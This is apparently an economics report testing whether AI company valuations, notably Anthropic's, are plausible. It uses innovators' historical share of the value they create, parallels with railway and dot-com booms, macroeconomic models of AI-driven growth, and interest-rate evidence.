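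Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year. The lower cost, however, lasts. At a cost of capital of 10%, an innovation that saves $100 a year for ever has these present values:

- Total value: $100 ÷ 0.10 = $1,000
- Innovator's extra profit: $7 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20) = about $23

The innovator keeps 2.3% of the value created, close to Nordhaus's figure. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) quotes 3.7% for the same period, probably from a later version of the work. Even at 3.7%, everyone else gained 26 times as much as the innovating companies.

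The estimate is a weak guide to AI because it covers all productivity growth, including gains from published science, better management and other improvements that nobody owned or tried to charge for. If half the gains came from such improvements, innovators would have kept 4.4% of the value of the rest. An average for the whole economy is also a poor guide to how much a single company with an unusually strong product can keep.

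Studies of deliberate spending on innovation point to a larger share. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, puts society's return on such spending at several times the innovator's own. If society's return is four times the innovator's, the innovator keeps a quarter. This share is larger partly because it includes the normal return on capital, which Nordhaus leaves out. For AI companies, 10% or 20% is therefore worth testing alongside 2%.

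### What these shares imply for AI

Anthropic would make $360 billion a year in profit if it kept 30% of the $1.2 trillion in revenue that a $2 trillion valuation requires in 2036. If that profit were 2% of the value its models created, the models would create $18 trillion of value a year ($360 billion ÷ 0.02). The table repeats the calculation for other shares and for the whole industry, which would make $1 trillion in profit on Damodaran's figures of $5 trillion in revenue and a 20% margin. It again uses $195 trillion for world GDP in 2036.

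| Share kept as profit | Value Anthropic must create each year | As a share of world GDP | Value all AI sellers must create each year | As a share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $18 trillion | 9.2% | $50 trillion | 26% |
| 7% | $5.1 trillion | 2.6% | $14 trillion | 7.3% |
| 10% | $3.6 trillion | 1.8% | $10 trillion | 5.1% |
| 20% | $1.8 trillion | 0.9% | $5 trillion | 2.6% |

If Anthropic keeps 2% of the value it creates, then to justify its valuation it alone would have to create more value than AI would by saving every office worker in the world 30% of their time. If it keeps 20%, saving them about 3.5% would be enough. The valuation is very hard to believe in the first case and fairly easy to believe in the second, so the assumed share matters more here than any forecast of AI's capabilities.

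The 2% row probably overstates the value required. Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over an innovation's whole life, and a company that keeps releasing new models would always have some that were recent enough to earn the higher initial share. Some of the $360 billion would also be a normal return on capital. But his figure covers the profits of all producers, and Anthropic's suppliers of chips and computing take a large part of the profit from its sales. If they made as much profit from those sales as Anthropic did, every value in Anthropic's column would double.

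The arithmetic is a bigger problem for people who infer the price of AI shares from the value of AI. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) blames the 1990s bubble in technology shares on this kind of reasoning. The alchemist expects to sell gold made from lead at today's price, but the price falls once others learn the trick. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of the 2004 paper, puts the value that companies could capture at about $400 billion rather than $6 trillion. The ratio is roughly 7%, the same as the initial share above.

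Users already seem to be getting most of the gain from AI chatbots. *What is Generative AI Worth?* describes experiments that offered US adults money to give up these tools for a month. The average user wanted $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. With 115 million adult users by then, the benefit comes to $172 billion a year, well above estimated US revenue from generative AI.

That total depends on a minority who value the tools very highly. The median user wanted only $11.40 a month to give them up, and if everyone wanted the same amount, the total would be about $16 billion. People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Even so, the result suggests that AI companies charge ordinary users far less than the tools are worth to them.

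### Railways

British investors put huge sums into railways in the 1840s, and they were right that people would use them. The industry's revenue rose from about £8.8 million in 1845 to £15.3 million in 1851, calculated from the network length and revenue per mile in *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). But an index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

The network had nearly tripled in length, so revenue per mile fell by 36%. Promoters had promised that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of their cost. The lines cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500, which is 2.5% to 5% before running costs. The East Anglian Railway did about as badly. Its promoters planned to build 87 miles of track for £764,400 and earn annual revenue of £93,074. By the end of 1848 they had spent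 £1,247,382 on 68 miles, and revenue in 1855 was only £46,694.

Odlyzko argues that false accounts hid the losses for a while but did not cause them. Honest, well-run companies also lost money on their new lines. Many people still blamed the losses on fraud, especially by the railway promoter George Hudson, who paid dividends to existing shareholders out of newly raised money.

Odlyzko told Harford that the railway mania of the 1830s "was a success, in the end, for those investors who ...", but that the manias of the 1840s and 1860s were not. Railways did not become very profitable even once the network was mature. Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts (2009), in *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?*, find that the return on capital at 15 major companies fell from 5.11% in 1872 to 4.29% in 1893. The return was generally below the cost of capital after the mid-1870s, and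 after 1897 shareholders made little or nothing in real terms.

Passengers did much better. *Time is money* (Leunig 2006) estimates that by 1912 they were getting benefits worth 6% of national income beyond what they paid in fares. An older estimate by the historian Gary Hawke, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, puts society's total return on railway investment at 15% to 20% a year between 1830 and 1870. The owners earned about 5% on their capital, which suggests they kept a quarter to a third of the gain. Railways could therefore disappoint their shareholders even when those shareholders kept far more of the gain than Nordhaus's 2%.

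Estimates for the United States show how uncertain the share kept by innovators is. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, calculate that the $8 billion invested in US railroads by 1890 earned society 48% a year, and that the railroads kept 7% of this, a return of about 3.4%, or $270 million a year. Most of the gain arose outside the transport sector. Cheap freight let factories expand in places where an extra dollar spent on materials, labour and equipment produced more than a dollar of output. Railroads could charge for carrying the goods but not for this surplus.

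The railroads' share depends on which of these gains to count. Taking US output in 1890 as roughly $12 billion:

| Gains counted, besides the railroads' own profit | Size, as a share of US output | Railroads' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper transport only (Robert Fogel's 1964 estimate) | 2.7% | about 45% |
| Also the expansion of other businesses, with the same population | 8.2% | about 21% |
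| Also the larger population that railroads made possible | about 30% | about 7% |

The railroads' profit is the same in every row, so the share they kept depends on which benefits are counted. Any estimate that AI sellers will keep 2%, 7% or 20% of the value they create also depends partly on that choice. The top row is closest to what a seller can hope to charge for, because customers know how much they save on freight or wages and will pay the supplier part of that saving.

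As with the railways of the 1840s, several companies are building AI data centres at once for the same customers, so the industry's revenue can grow quickly while each new project earns less than its owners planned. But AI chips may stay profitable for only three to six years, whereas much of the Victorian roadbed and many of the tunnels were still in use after 1950.

A glut of chips should therefore end sooner than a glut of railway lines, which is good for companies that survive it. But a crash would also leave the public with less. Kshirsagar observes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that society kept lasting benefits when investors lost money on railroads, electricity and telecommunications, and warns that it may not do so with generative AI.

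### Internet shares, search and cloud computing

In October 1999, investors valued internet companies at 21 times their sales. The Nasdaq index, which contained many of them, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Some companies' shares fell much faster, and six of the internet firms listed in the Journal of Accountancy lost between 54% and 93% of their share price from 23 August to 15 December 2000.

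The travel site Priceline fell furthest, although in August it had been worth only about three times its yearly sales. It survived, changed its name to Booking Holdings and had revenue of $23.7 billion in 2024. Someone who bought at the August price and held until the end of 2024 earned about 15% a year, but the investment first lost 93% of its value.

Anthropic is valued at 20 to 27 times its revenue run-rate, depending on the share count, which is about as high a multiple of sales as the internet companies had in 1999. But its October run-rate of $81 billion is nearly four times the combined sales of the 199 internet companies that Morgan Stanley tracked, which were $21 billion.

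Large and growing sales don't guarantee a good return at such a price. The table shows how buyers of shares in two of the most successful internet companies fared over ten years.

| Purchase | Company value | Multiple of yearly sales | Sales ten years later | Operating margin by then | Yearly return to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon at its peak in December 1999 | $37 billion | 22 | $24.5 billion (15-fold growth) | 5% | about 2% |
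| Google at its listing in August 2004 | $23 billion | 7 | $66 billion (21-fold growth) | 25% | about 30% |
| Amazon in April 2015, just before it first published its cloud results | $180 billion | 2 | $638 billion (7-fold growth) | 11% | about 25% |

Amazon's record, in the first row, should worry Anthropic's shareholders most. Amazon's sales grew by 31% a year from 1999 to 2009, the same rate that Anthropic needs for the next ten years, but Amazon started with about one-fiftieth of Anthropic's sales. Even so, its shares did not regain their 1999 peak until October 2009. By then it earned only 5 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales, and investors were no longer paying 22 times sales for it. December 1999 was the worst month of the boom to buy Amazon's shares, but Anthropic's share price was also at a record in early December 2026.

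Cloud computing, the rental of computers and storage over the internet, is the best example of a new technology whose sellers kept high margins. Amazon's cloud business grew from $4.6 billion of revenue in 2014 to $108 billion in 2024, when its operating margin was 37%. It supplied more than half of Amazon's operating profit that year, although retail sales also helped raise the share price. A few companies dominate the market because data centres are expensive to build, and customers tend to stay because moving their data and rewriting their software is slow and costly.

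AI models are also very expensive to develop, which should keep the number of leading sellers small. But customers can switch models much more easily than they can switch cloud providers, so AI companies will find it harder to keep such high margins.

Google's search engine had a different advantage because it handled around nine in ten searches and advertisers bid against one another for places beside the results. The price of an advertisement therefore rose with what a new customer was worth to the advertiser. AI model companies have no similar way to make customers bid against one another, except when computing power is scarce.

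Even Google probably kept only a tiny part of the value that search created. In a 2017 experiment by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, the median American wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in about $52 billion in the United States that year, or roughly $200 per adult, which is little more than 1% of $17,530. The experiment asked about losing every search engine, so its figure overstates the value of Google alone. Google's early shareholders still earned about 30% a year, partly because they had paid only seven times sales.

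## Economic models of how much output AI could add

A company that keeps only a few per cent of the value it creates can still earn a great deal if that value is large enough. Economists disagree about how much AI will add to world output. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a comparison of published forecasts, includes estimates of extra growth ranging from 0.25 to about 30 percentage points a year. The low estimates assume that AI makes some existing tasks cheaper, while the highest assume that it eventually does all tasks.

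### Adding up savings task by task

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, treats the economy as a collection of tasks and adds up what AI saves on them:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × labour cost saved per task × labour's part in the cost

Productivity here means *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that when a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, the whole economy gains roughly that part's share of output times the saving. Acemoglu's inputs are:

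- AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, and employers will find it worth using for 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, the average in early experiments with writers and customer-service agents.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the tasks, and equipment and buildings the rest.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = about 0.007

The economy would gain about 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year, before counting new investment. Companies would also invest in new equipment, which would bring the total rise in GDP to roughly 1% to 1.6%.

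Acemoglu's estimate already looks low. In May 2026, US employees reported that AI was saving 2.2% of all working hours, which is worth about 1.1% of US GDP at average pay. If three fifths of that time went into useful work, the United States would already have had the whole gain he expected over ten years. People may overstate the time they save, but they would have to overstate it a good deal for his estimate to hold.

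### Larger answers from the same formula

Other researchers have kept the formula and changed the inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses newer studies and a wider range of occupations, and projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035, about twice Acemoglu's. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* lists a forecast from economists at the European Central Bank of 0.29 percentage points a year, or about 3% over a decade. It also lists one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, or 2.5% to 6% over a decade.

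A much larger result comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which is based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. People finished tasks 8% faster for each year of progress in the leading models. Projecting such gains forward gives an average productivity gain of 175%, and the paper multiplies this by Acemoglu's other figures:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = about 0.20

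That is a 20% gain over ten years, 28 times Acemoglu's estimate. Replacing 27% with 175% multiplies his estimate by 6.5. The rest of the difference comes from leaving out the 23%, which amounts to assuming that employers use AI for every task it could affect. With the 23% put back, the gain is 4.6%.

A worker whose productivity rises by 175% does 2.75 times as much in an hour, so each task takes 64% less time. Using 64% instead of 175% as the cost saving lowers the economy-wide gain from 20% to about 7%, or to 1.7% if employers use AI for only 23% of the tasks. The 20% figure is right if buyers switch strongly towards the work that AI makes cheaper, and the 7% figure is right if they keep using tasks in the same proportions. The second condition seems closer to the paper's assumption that the economy's task structure stays fixed.

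*AI Economics* (2026) writes the formula with four factors, separating the tasks AI can do from those where using it is worthwhile. This distinction makes the formula clearer, because employers may take years to use an ability that AI already has. Anthropic's similar framework also includes how widely people use AI and how far it automates work instead of assisting with it. Anthropic says published estimates of AI's effect on productivity "span orders of magnitude".

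Better inputs would not correct for the effects that Acemoglu's formula omits. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the most important channels, such as faster research. If AI helped scientists find better batteries, the gain would far exceed the value of the hours saved in the laboratory. The critique argues that even a modest shift towards computing-heavy research could double productivity growth. That claim is speculative, but Acemoglu's result is best read as an estimate of the gains from cheaper office work, not of everything AI might do.

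### Why AI could do most of the work and earn little

The difference between the 7% and the 20% comes from how buyers respond when some tasks become cheap and others don't. Suppose filling an order takes ten one-hour tasks, none of which can be skipped. A firm has 100 hours of labour at $50 an hour, so it fills ten orders. AI then becomes able to do nine of the tasks, and the staff spend all their time on the tenth.

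| | Before AI | AI costs $0.50 a task | AI costs $0.05 a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders filled | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost per order | $500 | $54.50 | $50.45 |
| Paid to staff | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Paid for AI | $0 | $450 | $45 |
| AI's share of tasks | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| AI's share of spending | 0% | 8.3% | 0.9% |

If customers want the extra orders, output rises tenfold. AI does 90% of the tasks, but only 8.3% of the money goes to AI, and that share shrinks further as AI gets cheaper. The tenth task is a *bottleneck* because more AI can't raise output unless people also work more hours. The staff do very well, since the same hourly pay buys about nine times as many orders as before.

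Real buyers have more freedom to substitute one kind of work for another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, s:

change in (spending on AI ÷ spending on people) = change in (price of AI ÷ wage)¹⁻ˢ

In the example, the elasticity of substitution, s, is zero, so a tenfold fall in the price of automated work cuts spending on it tenfold relative to other work. If s is 0.5, the same cut takes a hundredfold fall in price, and would reduce automated work from half of all spending to 9%. If s is above 1, AI's share of spending rises as its price falls.

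Sellers can avoid this outcome if AI keeps learning new tasks faster than the old ones get cheap, or if they keep prices up. At $25 a task, half the wage, they would receive $225 of the $275 spent on each order, or 82%. The bottleneck argument therefore depends partly on competition, and it applies most strongly to older abilities, which rivals and open-weight models have already made very cheap.

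### Korinek and Suh: automation against investment

The argument no longer holds once AI can do the tenth task too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy approaching this point. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task humans can. The model ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, and machines become able to perform more demanding tasks every year. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the remaining human tasks hold back output.

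Growth comes from machines taking over more tasks and from companies investing in more machines. The effect on wages depends on which happens faster. Investment raises wages because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable, while automation can lower them by crowding people into fewer tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, points out that very fast automation can reduce wages even if some tasks always need people.

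| Scenario | When machines can do everything | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never; human-only tasks shrink by 1% a year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise nearly as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | Within 20 years | Grows 18% a year after automation | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Never, but many tasks go at once | Held back later by the remaining human tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

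The 18% follows from a few assumed numbers. Once machines can do everything, $100 of machinery produces $50 of output a year. Subtracting 10% for wear and 4% for people's preference for spending now, then dividing by 2, which reflects their wish to keep spending steady over time, gives:

(0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18

If $100 of machinery produced only $30 of output, growth would be 8%. Nobody has observed a fully automated economy, so the 18% figure is an illustration and not a forecast.

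Labour's share of income depends on how quickly the tasks only people can do disappear. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, if these tasks shrink by 1% a year, people keep about 57% of all income in the long run, even though machines eventually do almost every task, because the remaining human tasks are a bottleneck. People keep about 29% if the tasks shrink by 5% a year, and their share falls to zero at 9%. If the tasks shrink by more than 18% a year, wages collapse too.

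If human-only tasks shrink by between 9% and 18% a year, wages rise for ever but more slowly than output. At 12%, for example, output grows by 18% a year and wages by 12%, so labour's share of output must fall towards zero. The March 2024 version of the paper gives the limit of this share as one in this case, but that contradicts the paper's own growth rates.

The results depend most on whether there will always be harder tasks for people to move into. Korinek and Suh add that society might reserve some jobs, such as those of judges and priests, for humans. If scarce natural resources such as minerals or land receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the economy can't keep adding machines fast enough.

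### GATE: investment that pays for more investment

Korinek and Suh assume that AI improves at a set pace, whereas in *GATE* (2025), a model built by Epoch AI, the pace depends on spending. Developers spend money on chips and research, which let them train better AI and run more copies of it. As AI does more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. The economy can add "digital workers" by building more computers, so the number of human workers no longer limits output.

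The results are extreme. The default run had world output growing by 23% in 2027, according to *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast that discussed the model sceptically. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* lists 30% beside Epoch AI's name. The model produces these gains even though non-automated tasks act as bottlenecks. By default, however, people can move instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones, as the staff did in the example of the ten tasks. Users can instead assume that nobody changes tasks, which makes the bottlenecks much tighter.

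Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the GATE model was $25 trillion. Gartner estimates that AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026. Epoch AI considers it possible that the world is investing far too little, but the gap may instead arise because investment in GATE is chosen by an imaginary planner who counts the benefits to everybody, while real investors count only what they expect to earn. The history of innovation suggests that investors earn a small part of the total benefit, so a $25 trillion investment could ruin them even if it were excellent for the world.

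GATE's most important assumption is that enough computing will eventually automate all labour. Epoch AI concedes in *Announcing GATE* that the model lets AI without a body replace people in every task, though in practice much of the work would require robots. The model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster. In its documentation, Epoch AI calls the model's quantitative predictions much less reliable than its general lessons.

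GATE can't directly test a share price either, because it has no prices, wages or interest rates. It also has no competing companies, so it can't show what Anthropic or OpenAI would earn.

RAND, a US research organisation, has modelled a less extreme case. It compares a world where AI only assists people with one where AI can fully replace them. Annual growth is higher in the second world, by 3.8 percentage points on average and by 2.6 points in the median simulation. RAND describes this as an upper bound that assumes safe and successful deployment.

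### Restrepo: pay tied to the cost of computing

People would still earn wages in a fully automated economy, because computing would remain scarce. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which need not expand. As computing becomes more abundant, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows at the same rate as computing.

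No employer will pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could do the same work. Suppose a unit of computing produces $1 of output a year and replacing one worker takes 100,000 units. The worker can then earn at most $100,000. An economy with 1,000 such workers and 100 million units of computing produces:

$100 million from people + $100 million from computing = $200 million

The labour share starts at 50%. If computing grows thirtyfold, output rises to $3.1 billion and the labour share falls to 3.2%, although each worker still earns $100,000. In the long run the share falls to zero without pay falling.

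Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because some of them could leave and recreate the old economy without it. That holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, people who set up a farm without AI would still have to outbid data centres for them. Competition for scarce resources also helps explain why wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, where workers depend on a limited stock of machinery and automation gives the machinery's owners other uses for it.

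The model has no dates, but Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of when computing capacity could match that of all human brains. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all today's computers. If computing grew 3.4-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for running a model of fixed size, it would match eight billion brains in 9 to 13 years. This assumes that AGI needs no more computing than a brain to do the same work, which could be wrong by a factor of thousands. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo's definition of AGI in economic terms and describe his results as predictions about a world that has both AGI and abundant computing.

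Restrepo has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, but his result is not obviously good for its shareholders. In his model, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing. The knowledge of how to turn computing into work, which is the closest thing to what Anthropic sells, is free. Anthropic rents most of its computing, so on these assumptions the money would go to its suppliers.

Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion about chips. Computing may earn very high returns while it is scarce, perhaps for a long time, but it earns no more than other capital once companies have built enough. An economy could therefore pay almost nothing for labour without making AI sellers unusually profitable.

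In the full-automation models, AI revenue could exceed today's wage bill of $63 trillion. In the last example, income from computing reaches 30 times the entire wage bill, and the extra income comes from growth in output rather than from workers' pay. At 18% growth a year, world output would double in a little over four years. A market of $30 trillion would then be possible, but no economy like that has ever existed.

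### How fast organisations can change

Models of full automation usually assume that employers use AI soon after it becomes capable and affordable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change.

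Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If discovery took four years and trials eight, AI that made discovery instant would shorten the whole process by only a third. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard such delays as permanent, and they want researchers to ask how trials could become faster, for instance by replacing some of the testing with computer simulation.

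*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued that change would be gradual, comparing AI with electricity and the internet. Evidence from employers fits this view fairly well. Code review has held up software teams that write code faster with AI, and the share of companies reporting that AI affected their operating profit barely changed in a year.

The strongest counterevidence is that Anthropic's quarterly sales grew twelvefold in a year, which shows that some customers can change very quickly. But a small minority of businesses seems to supply most of that revenue, and a few technology firms can spend rapidly while hospitals and local governments change slowly.

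AI might remove some of the delays itself, most obviously by doing its own research. Kapoor and colleagues report rapid progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check. But in their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

They give a view on timing but no figure for growth. Timing matters to shareholders because waiting fifteen years instead of ten raises the revenue needed to justify Anthropic's price by about 60%.

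### The model results in dollars

The next table applies each result to a world GDP of $195 trillion in 2036, as before. Most of the estimates are for rich countries, so applying them to the whole world probably overstates the extra output. The last column compares that output with the $5 trillion of revenue that all AI sellers would together need that year by Damodaran's calculation.

| Source | Result | Extra world output in 2036 | Required revenue as a share of it |
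|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% over ten years | $1.4 trillion | about 370% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% by 2035 | $2.9 trillion | about 170% |
| OECD, in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* | 0.25–0.6 points a year | $5–12 trillion | 40–100% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% over ten years | $39 trillion | 13% |
| RAND | 3.8 points a year | $83 trillion | 6% |

If Acemoglu is right, the valuations make no sense. Anthropic alone would need $1.3 trillion of revenue in 2036 to justify its early December share price, and that is nearly the whole worldwide gain from AI. Employers would have to pay one company almost everything AI saved them. AI revenue could exceed the extra output, because AI can also take over work from people who then find no other paid work, but with a gain this small, employers would have little reason to buy so much AI.

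Even at the top of the OECD range, sellers would need revenue equal to two fifths of everything AI added to the economy. That is a very large share for buyers to give up, although it is not directly comparable with the few per cent that Nordhaus found innovators keep, which is profit.

Gains like those in the last two rows would easily cover the revenue AI sellers need, and the gains in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario would be far larger. If output grew normally until 2031 and then by 18% a year, the world would produce about $157 trillion more in 2036, in today's prices, than without the acceleration. All AI sellers together would need about 3% of that extra output.

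The models with the most room for AI revenue are the least informative about who would receive it. Competition could leave most of the gain with users, or with the owners of chips, land and energy. Growth as fast as in these models would probably also raise interest rates, so a company would need more revenue to justify each dollar of its price.

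## What share prices and interest rates imply about AI replacing labour

People who buy AI shares today don't know whether AI will add 1% to world output or take over all paid work. Some optimists think the second possibility alone makes the shares cheap, because the work is worth so much more than the companies. The companies' market values are present values, so they should be compared with the present value of the work.

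### The value of all future labour income

World labour income is roughly $60 trillion a year. If it grows by 4% a year for ever and investors discount it at 8%, its present value is:

$60 trillion ÷ (0.08 − 0.04) = $1,500 trillion

Damodaran's $5 trillion estimate for the value of all AI sellers is a third of one per cent of that. In *The AI boom is really a race to own the future*, an AI safety researcher makes this kind of argument, calling a $100 billion valuation "actually a small bet on having access to that free labor". The bet has since grown, as Anthropic alone was worth about 20 times as much in early December 2026.

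More importantly, the $1,500 trillion is what people can expect to earn. AI sellers would get only part of it, and only if AI replaced the workers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of full automation, sellers charge 20% of the old wage, and they keep 30% of their revenue after tax:

$1,500 trillion × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = $9 trillion

That assumes automation happens straight away. If it takes ten years, sellers miss the first ten years of profit, and the value falls to about $6.2 trillion. The shares still look slightly cheap at $5 trillion, but small changes in the inputs can reverse that. The next table starts from $6.2 trillion and changes each of the five inputs separately, then all of them together.

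| Input, with its starting value | Less favourable | Value | More favourable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of full automation (10%) | 5% | $3.1 trillion | 20% | $12.3 trillion |
| Price as a share of the old wage (20%) | 10% | $3.1 trillion | 40% | $12.3 trillion |
| After-tax margin (30%) | 15% | $3.1 trillion | 45% | $9.3 trillion |
| Cost of capital (8%) | 10% | $3.4 trillion | 7% | $9.0 trillion |
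| Years until full automation (10) | 20 | $4.2 trillion | 5 | $7.5 trillion |
| All five together | as above | $0.24 trillion | as above | $62 trillion |

Every change in the less favourable column makes the shares overpriced at $5 trillion. None of these changes is extreme, and nobody can estimate the chance of full automation to within a factor of two.

The calculation also leaves out the profits AI companies could make without full automation, which would raise the fair price. But replacing the world's workers would take a huge number of data centres. If AI companies sold new shares to pay for them and today's shareholders ended up with half of each company, those shareholders' part of the $6.2 trillion would be $3.1 trillion. Some of the eventual winners may also be companies that don't exist yet.

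The wage bill would also change as AI took it over. Epoch AI uses a standard production function to argue that human wages could fall below subsistence, because each extra worker adds less when equipment and land don't grow as fast as the workforce. In that function, output is proportional to labour raised to a power below 1. With a power of 0.65, adding nine AI workers for every person would cut pay for a given amount of work by 55%, but total spending on human and AI work would still rise about 4.5-fold.

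### Who else could take the value

On the assumptions above, very little of a replaced wage reaches AI shareholders. If an employer stops paying someone $100, the money divides like this:

- The employer and its customers keep $80.
- The AI seller spends $12 on computing, electricity, staff and other costs.
- Governments take $2 in profit tax.
- The AI seller's shareholders get $6.

Competition could push the shareholders' part even lower. *Is AI Really Eating the World?* argues that several companies would probably reach AGI at about the same time and undercut one another until prices were close to costs. A drug company that used AGI to find better drugs would profit from them, while the AI seller would earn little. A shortage of computing power would delay this price war, but the delay would mainly benefit whoever owns the chips.

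Chip makers might not keep the money either. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* points to Cisco, which sold the equipment that carried internet traffic. Cisco was right about the internet but still lost 86% of its market value. Once chips are plentiful, the owners of land and energy may gain instead.

Governments could gain far more than the $2 of profit tax, because faster growth raises most of their revenue. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) estimates the effect using official US budget rules of thumb. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, federal revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. An extra half a percentage point of growth would add $6.5 trillion, more than Damodaran's figure for all AI sellers, to the value of the future surpluses that back US government debt.

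These rules of thumb describe ordinary growth, in which wages rise with output. Full automation would shrink taxable wages, so governments would have to raise more from taxes on profits, computing or land. This is a further risk for AI shareholders, because the most successful AI companies would be an obvious source of that revenue.

### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

The 8% cost of capital might not survive the approach of full automation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting very fast growth should sharply raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. Expecting AI to kill everyone would have the same effect, because savings would be useless. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

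real interest rate = impatience + growth ÷ σ

Here σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If impatience is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

Chow and colleagues support this with prices of inflation-linked bonds and with professional forecasts from 89 countries. Long-term real rates were higher in countries and periods where forecasters expected faster growth. Forecast growth was far below 30% in every country, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size when growth is that fast.

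They consider share prices a poorer guide, because higher interest rates can cancel out the benefit of faster growth. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a company's dividends grow as fast as the economy. If growth is 2%, the interest rate is 5%, and the share is worth 1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02), or about 33 times next year's dividend. If growth is 5%, the interest rate is 11%, and the share is worth only about 17 times next year's dividend. News of faster growth can therefore lower share prices, even leaving aside the risk of extinction.

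In March 2026 Basil Halperin put the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds at 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He concluded that markets don't confidently expect growth of 10% or 30% a year, though they might expect 5%, which would be hard to detect. An earlier online post by Chow and colleagues said rates were low either because transformative AI is decades away or because markets badly underestimate it.

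But low rates are compatible with a small chance of full automation. If the economy grew by 30% a year for 30 years, people would be about 2,600 times richer, and an extra $100 from a bond would hardly matter to them. A 10% chance of this should therefore cut the bond's price by about 10%. Over 30 years, that adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly interest rate. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points. A real rate of 2.75% is good evidence against a widespread belief that explosive growth is likely, but it provides almost no evidence about the 10% chance in the $9 trillion calculation.

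Investors also disagree about why rates have risen. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) treats high long-term yields as a sign that the market expects AI to raise growth. Halperin thinks central banks' fight against inflation probably explains most of the rise since the pandemic, with some contribution from companies borrowing to build data centres. Rates would be higher under either explanation, so their level can't show which is right.

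The simple formula also has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a related point: if AI leads to new products that people badly want, people may keep saving to buy them later. People also save more when they fear losing their income.

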